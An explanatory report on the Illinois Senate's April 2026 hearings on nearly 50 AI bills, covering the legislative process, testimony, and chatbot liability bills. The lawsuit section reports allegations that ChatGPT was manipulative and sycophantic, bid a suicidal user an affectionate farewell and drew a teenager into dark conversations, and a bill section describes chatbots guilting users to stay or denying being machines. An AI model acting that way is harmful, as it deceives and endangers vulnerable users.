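# The Illinois Senate's April 2026 hearings on nearly 50 AI bills, and what became of the bills

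## How Illinois makes laws, and what it already required of AI

On 9 and 10 April 2026, an Illinois Senate subcommittee held two online hearings on nearly 50 bills about artificial intelligence (AI). The bills dealt with chatbots and children, consumer protection, privacy, education, data centers and the dangers of the most advanced models. Senators took testimony but cast no votes. The chair, Sen. Bill Cunningham of Chicago, wanted to hear the proposals and find the best way to proceed, according to Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026). In May, Senate Democrats announced a package of eight bills, which Cunningham, in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, credited to "months of hearings and collaboration". On 6 July, Gov. JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which gave large AI developers new reporting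 duties, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois acted despite a December 2025 presidential executive order against broad state regulation of AI.

### From filing to signature

The Illinois legislature, the General Assembly, has 59 senators and 118 representatives. Each General Assembly runs continuously for two years, so a bill introduced in the first year can still advance in the second. The 104th, whose members held the April hearings, began in January 2025 and ends in January 2027.

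A bill begins when a member files it. The state constitution requires each chamber to read the bill by title on three different days, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Illinois Legislative Glossary* describes what happens at each reading. The first reading introduces the bill, which then goes to a committee. Committee members hear witnesses, may amend the text, and vote on whether to recommend the bill to the full chamber. A bill that the committee never sends back dies in committee. The full chamber can adopt further amendments at second reading and votes on the bill at third reading. According to the League of Women Voters of Illinois' *How Laws Get Passed in Illinois*, passage takes 30 votes in the Senate and 60 in the House. Those are majorities of all the seats, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

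Members of the public can take part by filing witness slips, short forms on which they register support for or opposition to a bill.

The April sessions were subject matter hearings, at which a committee takes testimony on a topic or a group of bills without voting. The official notice for the first day, the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026), lists 47 bill numbers under "Subject Matter" and none under "Bills Assigned To Hearing". No bill could advance or fail that afternoon, and each still had to go through the ordinary steps to become law.

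Once a bill passes one chamber, it goes through readings, committee and a floor vote again in the other. If the House changes a Senate bill, the bill returns to the Senate for a concurrence vote, in which senators accept or reject the House's amendments. If they reject them, the House can withdraw its changes, or five members from each chamber can meet as a conference committee to try to settle the differences. Time is often the main obstacle, because the regular session usually ends on 31 May and a bill that the House amends in the last days of May may never get back to the Senate floor.

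The legislature then has 30 days to send a passed bill to the governor, who has 60 days to act on it, as Decatur Radio's *Hundreds of Bills Passed During the Spring Session* explains. A bill that passes on the last day of May can wait until late August. The governor can sign or veto a bill, and it becomes law if he does nothing for 60 days. He can also return it with specific changes, which is called an amendatory veto. Legislators may then accept his changes, override him with a three-fifths vote in each chamber, or let the bill die.

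The legislature meets for about two weeks in the autumn for a veto session, officially to consider vetoes. Legislators can also take up bills left over from spring, but under the state constitution, a bill that passes after 31 May cannot take effect before 1 June of the next year unless three-fifths of the members of each chamber vote for an earlier date. Any bill that has not passed by the end of the two-year term expires, and a sponsor who still wants it has to file it again.

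### Shell bills

The deadline for filing new bills comes only weeks into the session, well before most negotiations finish. Illinois legislators get around it with shell bills. The legislature's glossary defines one as "a bill that makes no substantive change in the law". Leaders file many of them early in the year, on a range of subjects. A member can later offer an amendment that replaces a shell's whole text with a real proposal. Because the shell is already partway through the process, the new text can reach a floor vote much sooner than a new bill could. The Caucus Blog (2025), a publication of Republicans in the Illinois House, counted more than 1,300 shell bills in 2025. Their descriptions include the word "TECH", which stands for a technical change, not technology.

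Senate Bill 316 shows how different a shell bill can become from its original text. Sen. Don Harmon, the Senate president, filed it on 24 January 2025 under the label "BUSINESS-TECH". As filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0316* (2025) has one section, which makes a change nobody wanted. It adds a second "the" to the sentence that names the Payday Loan Reform Act, so that the law "may be cited as the the Payday Loan Reform Act".

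More than 15 months later, on 11 May 2026, Sen. Laura Ellman of Naperville filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 316* (2026). It replaced everything after the enacting clause, the formula that opens every Illinois law, with ten pages on companion chatbots, which are designed for social or emotional conversation. This removed the payday loan provisions but kept the bill's number and its title, "An Act concerning business". The title matters because the constitution limits a bill to a single subject and an amendment has to be relevant to the bill it amends. "Business" is broad enough to cover both payday lenders and chatbot companies. Senators reworded the chatbot text again before they passed it.

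The Caucus Blog accepts that shells have legitimate uses, such as the state budget, which is never ready by the filing deadline, but objects that they reduce scrutiny. A new bill needs six days' public notice before a committee hears it, while an amendment may need only one hour. The blog also objects that witness slips stay attached to a bill's number, so if legislators move a proposal into a shell, the slips people filed for or against the original do not move with it.

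That second complaint fits SB 316 fairly well. Ellman had presented another chatbot bill, SB 3384, at the April hearing, and anyone who had filed a slip on it would have had to notice the switch and file again. The charge of secrecy fits less well, because senators had heard two days of public testimony on AI in April, a month before the amendment appeared, and the companies and advocates who testified knew that chatbot legislation was coming. But they could not have known the amendment's wording in April, and when it appeared they had less than three weeks until the usual end of the session.

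### The laws already in force

Illinois already had laws that applied to AI. Andrew Cunningham, a lobbyist for the Illinois Chamber of Commerce who shares a surname with the subcommittee's chair, argued that "our state laws are adaptive" and that people who misuse AI already face legal consequences. His statement to Schweikert appears in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*, an article for the news service Capitol News Illinois. Senators at the hearings thought the existing laws fell short, especially on chatbots.

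The oldest of them, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, has no provisions written for AI. It forbids private companies from collecting a person's fingerprint, voiceprint or scan of face or hand geometry without first explaining the purpose and getting written consent. The law has force because injured people can sue under it themselves, a power called a private right of action, instead of having to rely on the state. Damages start at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

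Schweikert cites AI meeting tools to show how the act applies to AI. These programs join a video call, record it and produce a transcript that shows who said what. A program that tells speakers apart by storing the pattern of each voice may be collecting voiceprints, possibly from people who never signed up for the product and do not know it is recording them. The legal question is then whether the company got consent, as it is with an employer's fingerprint clock. This is the Chamber's best example of an adaptive law, but it works only because the harm happens to involve a biometric measurement, which is not the case when a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice by text.

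Andrew Cunningham also pointed to state laws on image manipulation and intellectual property, which Illinois adopted piecemeal. Since 1 January 2024, a person who appears in a sexually explicit digital forgery has been able to sue anyone who spreads it without consent. An amendment to the Right of Publicity Act, in force since 1 January 2025, extends people's control over the commercial use of their identity to "digital replicas", computer-made imitations of a voice or likeness, and lets them sue over unauthorized ones. Another change that took effect that day brought AI-generated sexual images of children under the criminal law. A separate 2024 act protects performers from vaguely worded contracts that let a company use a digital copy in place of their work.

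On 1 August 2025, Pritzker signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which regulates AI in therapy and took effect immediately. Becker's Hospital Review's *Illinois bans AI therapy without clinician oversight* reports that under the act, AI may not make independent therapeutic decisions, interact directly with patients in therapy, detect emotions or mental states, or produce treatment plans that a clinician has not reviewed. Licensed professionals may still use it for support work, such as appointment reminders or analyzing anonymized data, if they keep full responsibility and the patient gives informed consent. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

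The therapy law came out of worry about chatbots in mental health services for young people, which was also a large theme of the April hearings. But the law regulates only therapy, and it exempts religious counseling, peer support and publicly available self-help materials. A general-purpose chatbot that a lonely 15-year-old treats as a friend is hard to describe as a therapy service. Several of the April bills were meant to cover such chatbots.

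### The hiring law and its missing rules

The broadest AI law in force in Illinois in April 2026 was House Bill 3773, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act that governs employers' use of AI. Pritzker signed it on 9 August 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, against a protected class, such as people of a particular race or sex. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, training, discipline, discharge and the terms of employment. Employers also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected class, since an address in a segregated city can suggest a person's race. They must notify workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions.

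The amendment has no enforcement scheme of its own. According to *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, a guide from SHRM, an association of human resources managers, people can file an administrative charge or a civil suit in state circuit court, as the Human Rights Act already allows. The Illinois Department of Human Rights is responsible for writing the rules, and Workforce Bulletin notes that the legislature expressly left it to the department to decide which circumstances require notice, when employers must give it, and how.

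This prompted the Chamber's complaint. In April Andrew Cunningham said the law had taken effect on 1 January without any rules to implement it, making compliance "extraordinarily cumbersome" for businesses. He offered this as a warning about broad AI legislation.

He had the dates right. The department had almost 17 months between the signing and the effective date. In December 2025 it was still discussing a draft with business groups, including NFIB (2025), which represents small firms. In March 2026 the rules remained a draft, according to ISACo's *Navigating the Future of Fair Hiring* (2026), a guide for county governments. They had yet to go through formal rulemaking, including approval by the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, through which legislators check how agencies carry out the law.

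The law still applied while the rules were missing. Its bans on discriminatory use and on zip codes as a proxy can be understood without rules. But employers did lack guidance on the notice, and the complaint is sound on that point, because the statute requires a notice and leaves the details to the department.

The department formally proposed rules on 15 May 2026, a month after the hearings. Its announcement, the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment (Public Act 103-0804)* (2026), gave the public until 29 June to comment and set a hearing for 10 June. The proposal would have ended much of the uncertainty, at some cost to employers. The law firm Seyfarth went through it in Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). An employer would count as using AI whenever a system "influences or facilitates" a covered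 decision, even if a human made the final choice. Résumé screening, targeted job advertisements, the analysis of a candidate's face or voice in an interview, and software that assigns work or tracks productivity would all qualify. Each notice would have to contain:

- the system's developer, product name and vendor;
- the employment decision it influences;
- its purpose and the categories of data it collects;
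- the types of job involved;
- a contact for questions;
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation.

Employers would have had to publish this in several places, including handbooks, physical postings, websites and job advertisements. Outside recruiters and software vendors could have shared the duty if they exercised enough control over the decision. Seyfarth's lawyers thought the rules, unless revised, could cover far more uses of AI than other states' laws did.

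On 2 June, 18 days after publishing the proposal, the department withdrew it and canceled the hearing. It said it needed to keep working with other state agencies and described the withdrawal as temporary, but gave no new timetable. Ogletree Deakins (2026), another employment law firm, called the move a surprise. The department appears to have issued neither final rules nor a new proposal by early December 2026, so employers were still deciding for themselves what a proper notice looks like near the end of the law's first year.

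## How the two April hearings were arranged and who spoke

By early March 2026, the Illinois Senate had sent 55 bills on AI, personal data, social media and related subjects to the Executive Committee's AI and Social Media subcommittee. The subcommittee has three members, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media* page: the chair, Bill Cunningham, and the vice-chair, Cristina Castro, both Democrats, and Sue Rezin, a Republican.

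Senate Bill 3261, on AI safety, took a typical route. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), Sen. Mary Edly-Allen of Libertyville filed it on 3 February, and it went the same day to the Assignments Committee, which decides where each bill goes. That committee sent it to the Executive Committee on 17 February, and it reached the subcommittee the next day.

On 26 March the subcommittee posted notices for two online sessions, at 1:30 pm on Thursday 9 April and at noon on Friday 10 April. Witnesses had to ask in advance to testify and then joined by Zoom. The first day's notice lists 47 bills. The second day's notice lists the same bills except SB 3368, a chatbot bill that Rezin presented on the first day. Senators took no votes at either session.

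Eight of the subcommittee's 55 bills were on neither notice. Five of those were Rezin's, and four of the eight had the same or almost the same label as a bill on the agenda.

Both notices list nearly all the bills, so they don't show when each one came up. The witnesses' papers name panels "Youth General" and "Privacy Group 1", so the subcommittee evidently took the bills in groups. The hearings lasted nearly 11 hours in total, according to Schweikert (2026), in *Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence*. That averages about 14 minutes per bill for the sponsor, the witnesses and any questions.

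### What was on the agenda

Press accounts of the topics differ. Cutinello listed AI, consumer protection and data centers. Schweikert added privacy and education, and mentioned bills on AI in state government. The table below sorts the 47 bills mainly by the short labels that the Illinois General Assembly gives every bill. Some bills would fit in two rows, such as SB 3261, which covers both advanced models and children's safety.

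| Subject | Number of bills | Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 9 | 1858, 1995, 2273, 2875, 2994, 3180, 3278, 3603, 3890 |
| Social media and online age checks | 7 | 2823, 3046, 3264, 3454, 3945, 3977, 4046 |
| Data centers, crypto mining and groundwater | 7 | 2181, 3030, 3120, 3761, 3830, 4004, 4016 |
| Chatbots, disclosure of AI use, liability for harm | 5 | 2995, 3262, 3368, 3384, 3502 |
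| Prices, rents and event tickets | 4 | 1996, 2255, 3602, 3678 |
| Safety of advanced models | 3 | 3261, 3312, 3444 |
| Health care | 3 | 2993, 3027, 3702 |
| Schools | 3 | 3358, 3492, 3735 |
| Work and discrimination | 3 | 3364, 3571, 3601 |
| Other (an AI impact study, the origin of digital content, evidence in marriage cases) | 3 | 2927, 3263, 3901 |

The agenda included privacy, education and data centers, and several rows of the table involve consumer protection. State government was not a separate subject. The closest bills were SB 1858, on criminal justice data that companies hold for Illinois government bodies, and SB 2927, which involves the state commerce department in a study of AI's impact. Schweikert's remark about state government referred to committees in both chambers, not specifically to these two hearings.

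Not all of the bills were about AI, although they are usually described as "nearly 50 bills about AI". Only 17 of the 47 labels mention AI or chatbots. Some of the other bills would also regulate AI. SB 3890, a privacy bill, would require risk assessments for high-risk AI systems, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. But others covered ticket-buying bots, age checks for adult websites and the protection of an aquifer.

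Sixteen senators sponsored the 47 bills. Rachel Ventura, a Joliet Democrat, had nine, more than anyone else, and three Republicans had seven between them. Two of the subcommittee's three members had bills on the list. Rezin had five, and Cunningham, the chair, had one, SB 3444, which Cutinello describes as an initiative of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The subcommittee heard testimony on this and rival approaches to AI safety.

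### Who testified

Several witnesses spoke for the technology industry. Jarrett Catlin represented TechNet, a national policy group for the industry, and Bethany Abbate represented the Software and Information Industry Association. Caitlin Niedermeyer came from OpenAI's global affairs team. Meghan Pensyl represented the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and OpenAI.

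At least one of them supported some regulation. In her prepared statement, *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026) backed legal duties for companies whose AI helps decide who gets housing, health care or a job. Those companies would have to run a risk management program and carry out impact assessments, which means identifying what harm a system might do, estimating how bad it could be and recording what they did about it. She opposed a state requirement for outside audits because, she said, no professional body certifies AI auditors and an auditor might need access to trade secrets or personal data. She also opposed product liability for AI, under which a manufacturer can owe damages even if it took every reasonable precaution, because the harm often depends on how a customer uses the system.

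Industry groups also wanted only the attorney general to enforce any new law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, wrote to the subcommittee on 8 April to argue for this. CCIA (2026) said that lawsuits are expensive and that all 20 states with a comprehensive privacy law leave enforcement to their attorneys general. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue, and the industry's experience with it probably explains some of its strong feeling about enforcement. CCIA also asked for a chance to fix violations before any penalty, and for 18 to 24 months to prepare. The next day it warned publicly that loosely worded chatbot bills could cover ordinary customer service tools, and that age checks could push websites into collecting government IDs or biometric data.

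On the other side, Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, told senators that rules were essential as AI developed. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, spoke about tort law, the branch of civil law that lets people seek compensation for harm. Several senators presented and argued for their own bills.

The second day drew less attention. Its panel on young people included written testimony from Jenna Hopkins of the Polarization & Extremism Research & Innovation Lab at American University. In *Integrating a Public Health-Informed Approach into Online Youth Safety Policy* (2026), Hopkins supported measures like those in SB 3264, Ventura's bill on social media safety. She asked senators to treat online violence and exploitation as a public health problem and to put most of the effort into prevention before anyone is at risk. That could mean teaching children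 to judge what they read online, or limiting features such as "infinite scroll" that keep them on a site. Her main example was "764", a network that exploits and radicalizes children, which federal prosecutors in central Illinois had warned about in March. Her testimony was mostly about online platforms, and much of it would have applied before chatbots existed.

### Election money and a poll

The hearings came about three weeks after the Illinois primary elections of 17 March. Schweikert reported that AI industry donors had spent millions of dollars on "pro-AI" candidates, with "mixed results in statewide and national races". She gives no total, names no candidates, and does not connect the money to the state senators who held the hearings. In the days before the primary, human resources managers lobbied at the Capitol over AI in business and employment.

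Wisor told the subcommittee that polling showed most Illinois residents support regulating AI, especially to protect minors. Cutinello's report of his testimony does not name the pollster or give the question or the percentage, so it is hard to put much weight on the claim. Even a large majority for regulation in general would not show whether people wanted it from Springfield or from Congress, the question the industry had raised.

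### The patchwork argument

Catlin said his group's "core concern" was the creation of "a patchwork environment, making Illinois a compliance outlier". Different industry groups supplied different steps of this argument.

Software companies generally sell across state lines, so if every state writes its own AI law, a company has to follow all of them at once. The number of these laws is growing. An executive of SHRM, the human resources association, told Schweikert that Illinois was one of 19 states that had begun to regulate AI to some extent.

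Even small differences between those laws can be costly. CCIA gave the example of privacy. Systems for managing people's data are expensive to build, so a state can create a disproportionate burden by defining a term slightly differently or adding one duty. Large companies can absorb that cost more easily than small ones, so new firms may stay out of the market, which reduces competition. Consumers also lose track of which rights they have in which state. Catlin went further and warned that some companies might stop operating in Illinois.

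The industry proposed two approaches. Pensyl thought a single national law would work best, particularly for the most advanced models, because those models raise national security questions. Failing that, she wanted Illinois's rules to be "interoperable" with those elsewhere, so that companies could use one compliance program in several markets. CCIA similarly asked senators to copy definitions and duties from other states' privacy laws, and it praised SB 2875 because much of the bill already did so.

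The first answer was that Illinois should wait for a federal law, but Congress had not passed one and the president's December order opposed broad AI regulation, so waiting would have meant having no new rules for some time. The second was about how to draft a bill. A senator could accept it and still vote for a strict bill, as long as other states had passed much the same one.

The concern for small companies is more convincing for some bills than for others. A general privacy law applies to many ordinary businesses, and compliance has fixed costs, though CCIA's letter gives no dollar figure for them. SB 3261 would have applied only to developers of advanced models with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot developers with at least $25 million. Most start-ups would have fallen well below both thresholds. The threat to leave is weakest for the biggest companies, which would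 have to cut off their Illinois users to escape an Illinois law.

### How senators and other witnesses replied

Edly-Allen responded by comparing AI to social media. She said government had failed to put guardrails on social media early, and "we cannot afford to get AI wrong" as well. Her comparison is a good reply to the advice to wait, since harm can spread for years while legislators hope for a better law from somewhere else. It does not address the industry's other complaint, the cost of complying with many different laws. Rezin, the subcommittee's Republican, agreed that guardrails were needed, particularly for minors, and said her aim was not to stifle innovation.

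Ramakrishnan testified that families were already suing chatbot companies "through the common law in various states", which is law that judges have built up case by case. He thought those suits "absolutely are not enough" as AI grows more powerful, but saw them as a basis for new statutes. If he is right, AI companies already face legal standards that vary from state to state, and blocking new statutes would not give them a uniform system. It might leave them less certain of their duties, because a statute sets out its requirements in advance, while a court usually decides after the harm.

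Niedermeyer, speaking from within the industry, still wanted the federal government to lead on the safety of advanced models. But she told the subcommittee that Illinois, California and New York also had a role in "advancing aligned frameworks", which could create "a de facto national direction of travel", Maggie Dougherty of Capitol News Illinois reported. A week after the hearings, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would continue to work with states in the absence of federal legislation.

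This was a deliberate strategy that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls "reverse federalism," in which enough states pass similar laws that the result resembles a national system. Gizmodo, drawing on a Politico report, described it as lobbying to make the patchwork of state laws as favorable to OpenAI as possible. By July, Lehane was counting Illinois, along with California and New York, as states that had moved the country toward a common baseline (*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, 2026).

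Both descriptions can be true. Matching state laws would remove much of the patchwork problem, at least for advanced models, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to want them. It also had a stake in what those laws said. In April it was backing SB 3444, which included a liability shield that would protect a company from lawsuits over a harm if it had met stated conditions. OpenAI's support for state action therefore did not show which Illinois bill it would accept.

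### Does the 40% figure hold up?

Cunningham expanded on this idea in May, when Senate Democrats announced their package. He told Schweikert that California and New York had already passed "pretty meaningful AI regulation" and that "we believe that our three states will cover about 40%" of the US AI market. If so, the three states could set something close to a national standard without Congress. Dougherty repeated the figure in July, attributing the estimate to lawmakers, and noted that the three states have only about 20% of the US population.

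Cunningham gave no source and did not explain whether "market" meant sales, users or something else. The closest available check is data on where people use Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic has found that use varies widely by place, and in Washington, D.C., it was 3.82 times what the city's population would predict. According to Singulariki, a website that presents figures on AI use by state, California accounts for 17.6% of US use, New York for 15.7% and Illinois for 3.7%. The total, 37%, is close to Cunningham's number.

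The match is not strong evidence. Singulariki is a secondary source, and its California figure is well below the roughly 25% in Axios' *California is among the top states for AI use* (2025), which also drew on Anthropic's data. Claude is only one product, and Californians use it heavily for computing work, so its users may not be typical. A share of use is also not the same as a share of revenue, since one large business contract can be worth far more than thousands of free accounts. The 40% figure is a reasonable guess if Cunningham meant use, but it is unsupported if he meant revenue.

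Illinois contributes little to the total. Its 3.7% share is about what its population would predict, and California and New York together account for a third of national use without it. Illinois mattered mainly as a third large state with similar rules, which made it harder to dismiss California and New York as exceptions.

The exact percentage may also matter less than Cunningham suggested. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the three states' laws on advanced models apply to any developer whose models people there can use, wherever the company is based. A developer that wants customers in even one of those states therefore has to comply there. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many of these companies to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, much as global firms adopted the European Union's data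 protection rules worldwide to avoid running separate systems. That seems likely for the few companies that build the most advanced models, because their safety procedures would be awkward to vary by state. It is less likely for a ticket seller or a landlord's pricing software, which can apply Illinois rules only in Illinois.

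## The bills on chatbots, children and liability for harm

Four of the bills that senators presented on 9 April concerned companies' duties to chatbot users. Edly-Allen's SB 3262 would have banned some manipulative features. Rezin's SB 3368 would have stopped companies from disclaiming responsibility for harmful answers, and required a parent's consent before a child could use a companion chatbot. Ellman's SB 3384 would have required a protocol for users who mention suicide. Ventura's SB 3502 would have defined AI as a product, so that people could sue over a badly designed chatbot much as they can over a badly designed car. Cutinello gives the number of Ventura's bill as SB 2502, but the agenda on the Illinois General Assembly's website lists SB 3502, and the text of that bill matches the description.

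### The lawsuits behind the bills

Rezin told the subcommittee that children had died by suicide after using AI companions and that their families had settled with the companies out of court. Such settlements produce no ruling for later courts to follow. Wisor, of the Secure AI Project, testified that "at least seven families" had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide.

The suits against OpenAI go back to August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. The same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how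 it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and "dangerously sycophantic" (too ready to flatter and agree). One suit concerned Amaurie Lacey, who was 17, and another concerned Zane Shamblin, who was 23. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that when Shamblin indicated at about 4 am that it was time to end his life, ChatGPT replied with an affectionate farewell. Wisor cannot have meant these seven families, because six of the suits were on behalf of adults and only four of the seven people had died by suicide. He may also have been counting suits against other chatbot companies.

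In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI so that one judge could handle them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raine and Lacey suits. Five of the eight cases that lawyers described in their request involved deaths. The dead were aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so a law that protected only children would not have covered three of them.

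By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died in April 2026, less than two weeks after the Illinois hearings. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew Mathias, unprompted, into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, said Mathias had no history of mental health problems.

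Other cases are proceeding elsewhere. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On 14 October eight state attorneys general, not including Illinois's, sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of falsely promising, particularly to parents, that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

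These complaints give only one side's account of conversations that ended badly. They cannot show how often chatbots fail or help suicidal users, or whether a particular person would have lived without using a chatbot. Press accounts of the Illinois hearings mention lawsuits but no studies that measured these things. The suits do show that the problem is not limited to products sold as artificial friends, since ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant.

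### When a chatbot counts as a product

The families rely mostly on tort law that judges developed long before chatbots existed. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the company had a duty to take care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and that its carelessness caused an injury. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide, because courts have often treated suicide as the person's independent act. The plaintiff also needs evidence of what the company did wrong, and most of it is in the company's files.

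Under strict product liability, a manufacturer owes damages if a defect made its product unreasonably dangerous and the product hurt someone, even if the manufacturer was careful. The defect can be a mistake in production, a missing warning or a dangerous design. The chatbot suits are largely about design. Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, which is one of the usual tests for a defective design. Another is whether a safer design was practical. A safer chatbot might end certain conversations or stop acting like a close friend.

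Strict liability generally applies to products and not to services. Someone burned by a faulty kettle doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but a patient harmed by a doctor usually has to prove that the doctor was. Software is hard to classify because nobody receives a physical object and the company runs the program on its own computers. OpenAI argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families could still sue for negligence but would lose their strict liability claim. The families reply that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects like any other. The question was still open at the start of December.

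A bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue AI developers over defective design and failure to warn, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the Illinois House, HB 5044 would have classified chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had drafted the model for the bill, testified for it in May as a route to justice for people whom chatbots had severely harmed. SB 3502, the Senate's version of the idea, was considerably milder.

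### What the four bills would have required

The text of SB 3262, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act*, covers any program that can keep up a long-term, emotionally responsive relationship with a user. It presumes that a program qualifies if it remembers past conversations, so a general-purpose assistant with a memory would probably count. The bill names three features:

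- rewards or praise delivered at unpredictable intervals to keep the user engaged, which is how slot machines work;
- messages of pretended loneliness, guilt or distress when the user tries to leave;
- false statements about what the program is, including a denial that it is a machine.

Under the bill's text, adults could turn the features on for themselves, but nobody could turn them on for a minor. This is stricter than Cutinello's description, which says minors could use the features with an adult's permission. Companies would also have had to keep a visible notice on screen that the user was talking to an AI, interrupt a conversation when they detected a risk of suicide, and pay for an independent audit every two years. Each year, they would have had to tell the attorney general how many times the crisis protocol had been triggered.

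SB 3368, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), has two parts. One covers chatbots in general, including those that answer questions for a bank or an airline. It would have barred companies that deploy chatbots from using their terms of service to disclaim liability for misleading or harmful information. A company would have had 30 days to put right a financial loss, but no grace period for bodily harm. During the hearings, Rezin argued that a company whose AI cost people their savings or injured them should not be able "to hide behind a computer algorithm", as Schweikert reported. This part of the bill would have removed a defense, but an injured customer would still have needed a legal claim, such as negligence.

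The other part covers companion chatbots and creates separate liability. A company would have had to use reasonable and feasible methods to identify minors and block them until a parent consented. If any user expressed thoughts of self-harm, the company would have had to show a crisis contact and lock the person out for at least 24 hours, or three days for a minor. None of the other three bills required a lockout. A lockout would stop a conversation that was making things worse, but it could also teach teenagers to hide such thoughts from the chatbot, or leave a lonely person with nobody to talk to.

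Ellman's bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (2026), would have required the least of companies. They would have had to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a service such as the 988 crisis line. They would also have had to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours afterward, that they were not talking to a human. The bill made no distinction between adults and children, but it defined a companion narrowly, as a program that remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a personal dialogue. It exempted tools designed and marketed primarily for research, efficiency or technical help. OpenAI could have argued that this exemption covered ChatGPT, the product at the center of most of the lawsuits described above.

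SB 3502, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), defines generative AI systems as products and sets out when their developers are liable for harm. Although the bill is labeled "product liability", its standard is reasonable care, which makes it close to a negligence law. A plaintiff would have had to prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger and that a safer design was practical. Courts would have presumed a product sound if the company had tested it thoroughly, reduced foreseeable risks, disclosed them and kept records, but a plaintiff could have challenged that presumption.

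Parts of the bill would have helped plaintiffs. It would have preserved other product liability claims unless they directly conflicted with it, and it would have covered harm from before the law took effect. A plaintiff's own fault would have reduced damages but never ruled them out, whereas ordinary Illinois law bars recovery for anyone more than 50% at fault. Ventura told senators that without such rules "we are effectively beta testing powerful systems on the entire public". Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats that hoping technology companies would "do the right thing" had failed.

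The bill had drafting problems. Read literally, one section required a plaintiff to prove all three of careless design, careless warnings and a broken warranty, although later paragraphs treated these as separate claims. Another line would have required the plaintiff to prove that the developer had accounted for foreseeable uses of its system, when a plaintiff would want to show that it had not. Amendments could have fixed both problems, but as introduced, the bill might have made some suits harder to win.

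### One conversation under four bills

Suppose a 15-year-old in Peoria has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for two months. The chatbot remembers what she tells it. One night she writes that she no longer wants to be alive. The table assumes that the chatbot meets each bill's definition.

| Bill | What the company must do | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3262 | Interrupt the conversation at once and give direct access to a crisis hotline and a text line | The attorney general, for up to $10,000 per violation; the girl, if a violation injured her |
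| SB 3368 | Already have a parent's consent; show a crisis contact and lock her out for at least three days | The girl, if she harms herself as a result of the chatbot |
| SB 3384 | Detect what she means and refer her to a crisis service | Only the attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| SB 3502 | Nothing specific that night, but the system's design must show reasonable care | The girl, or others who suffer a loss because of her injury |

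Ellman's bill would let the user keep chatting after seeing the referral. Edly-Allen's would require the chatbot to end the conversation, but the user could return a minute later. It would also prohibit the chatbot from begging a user to stay when they try to log off.

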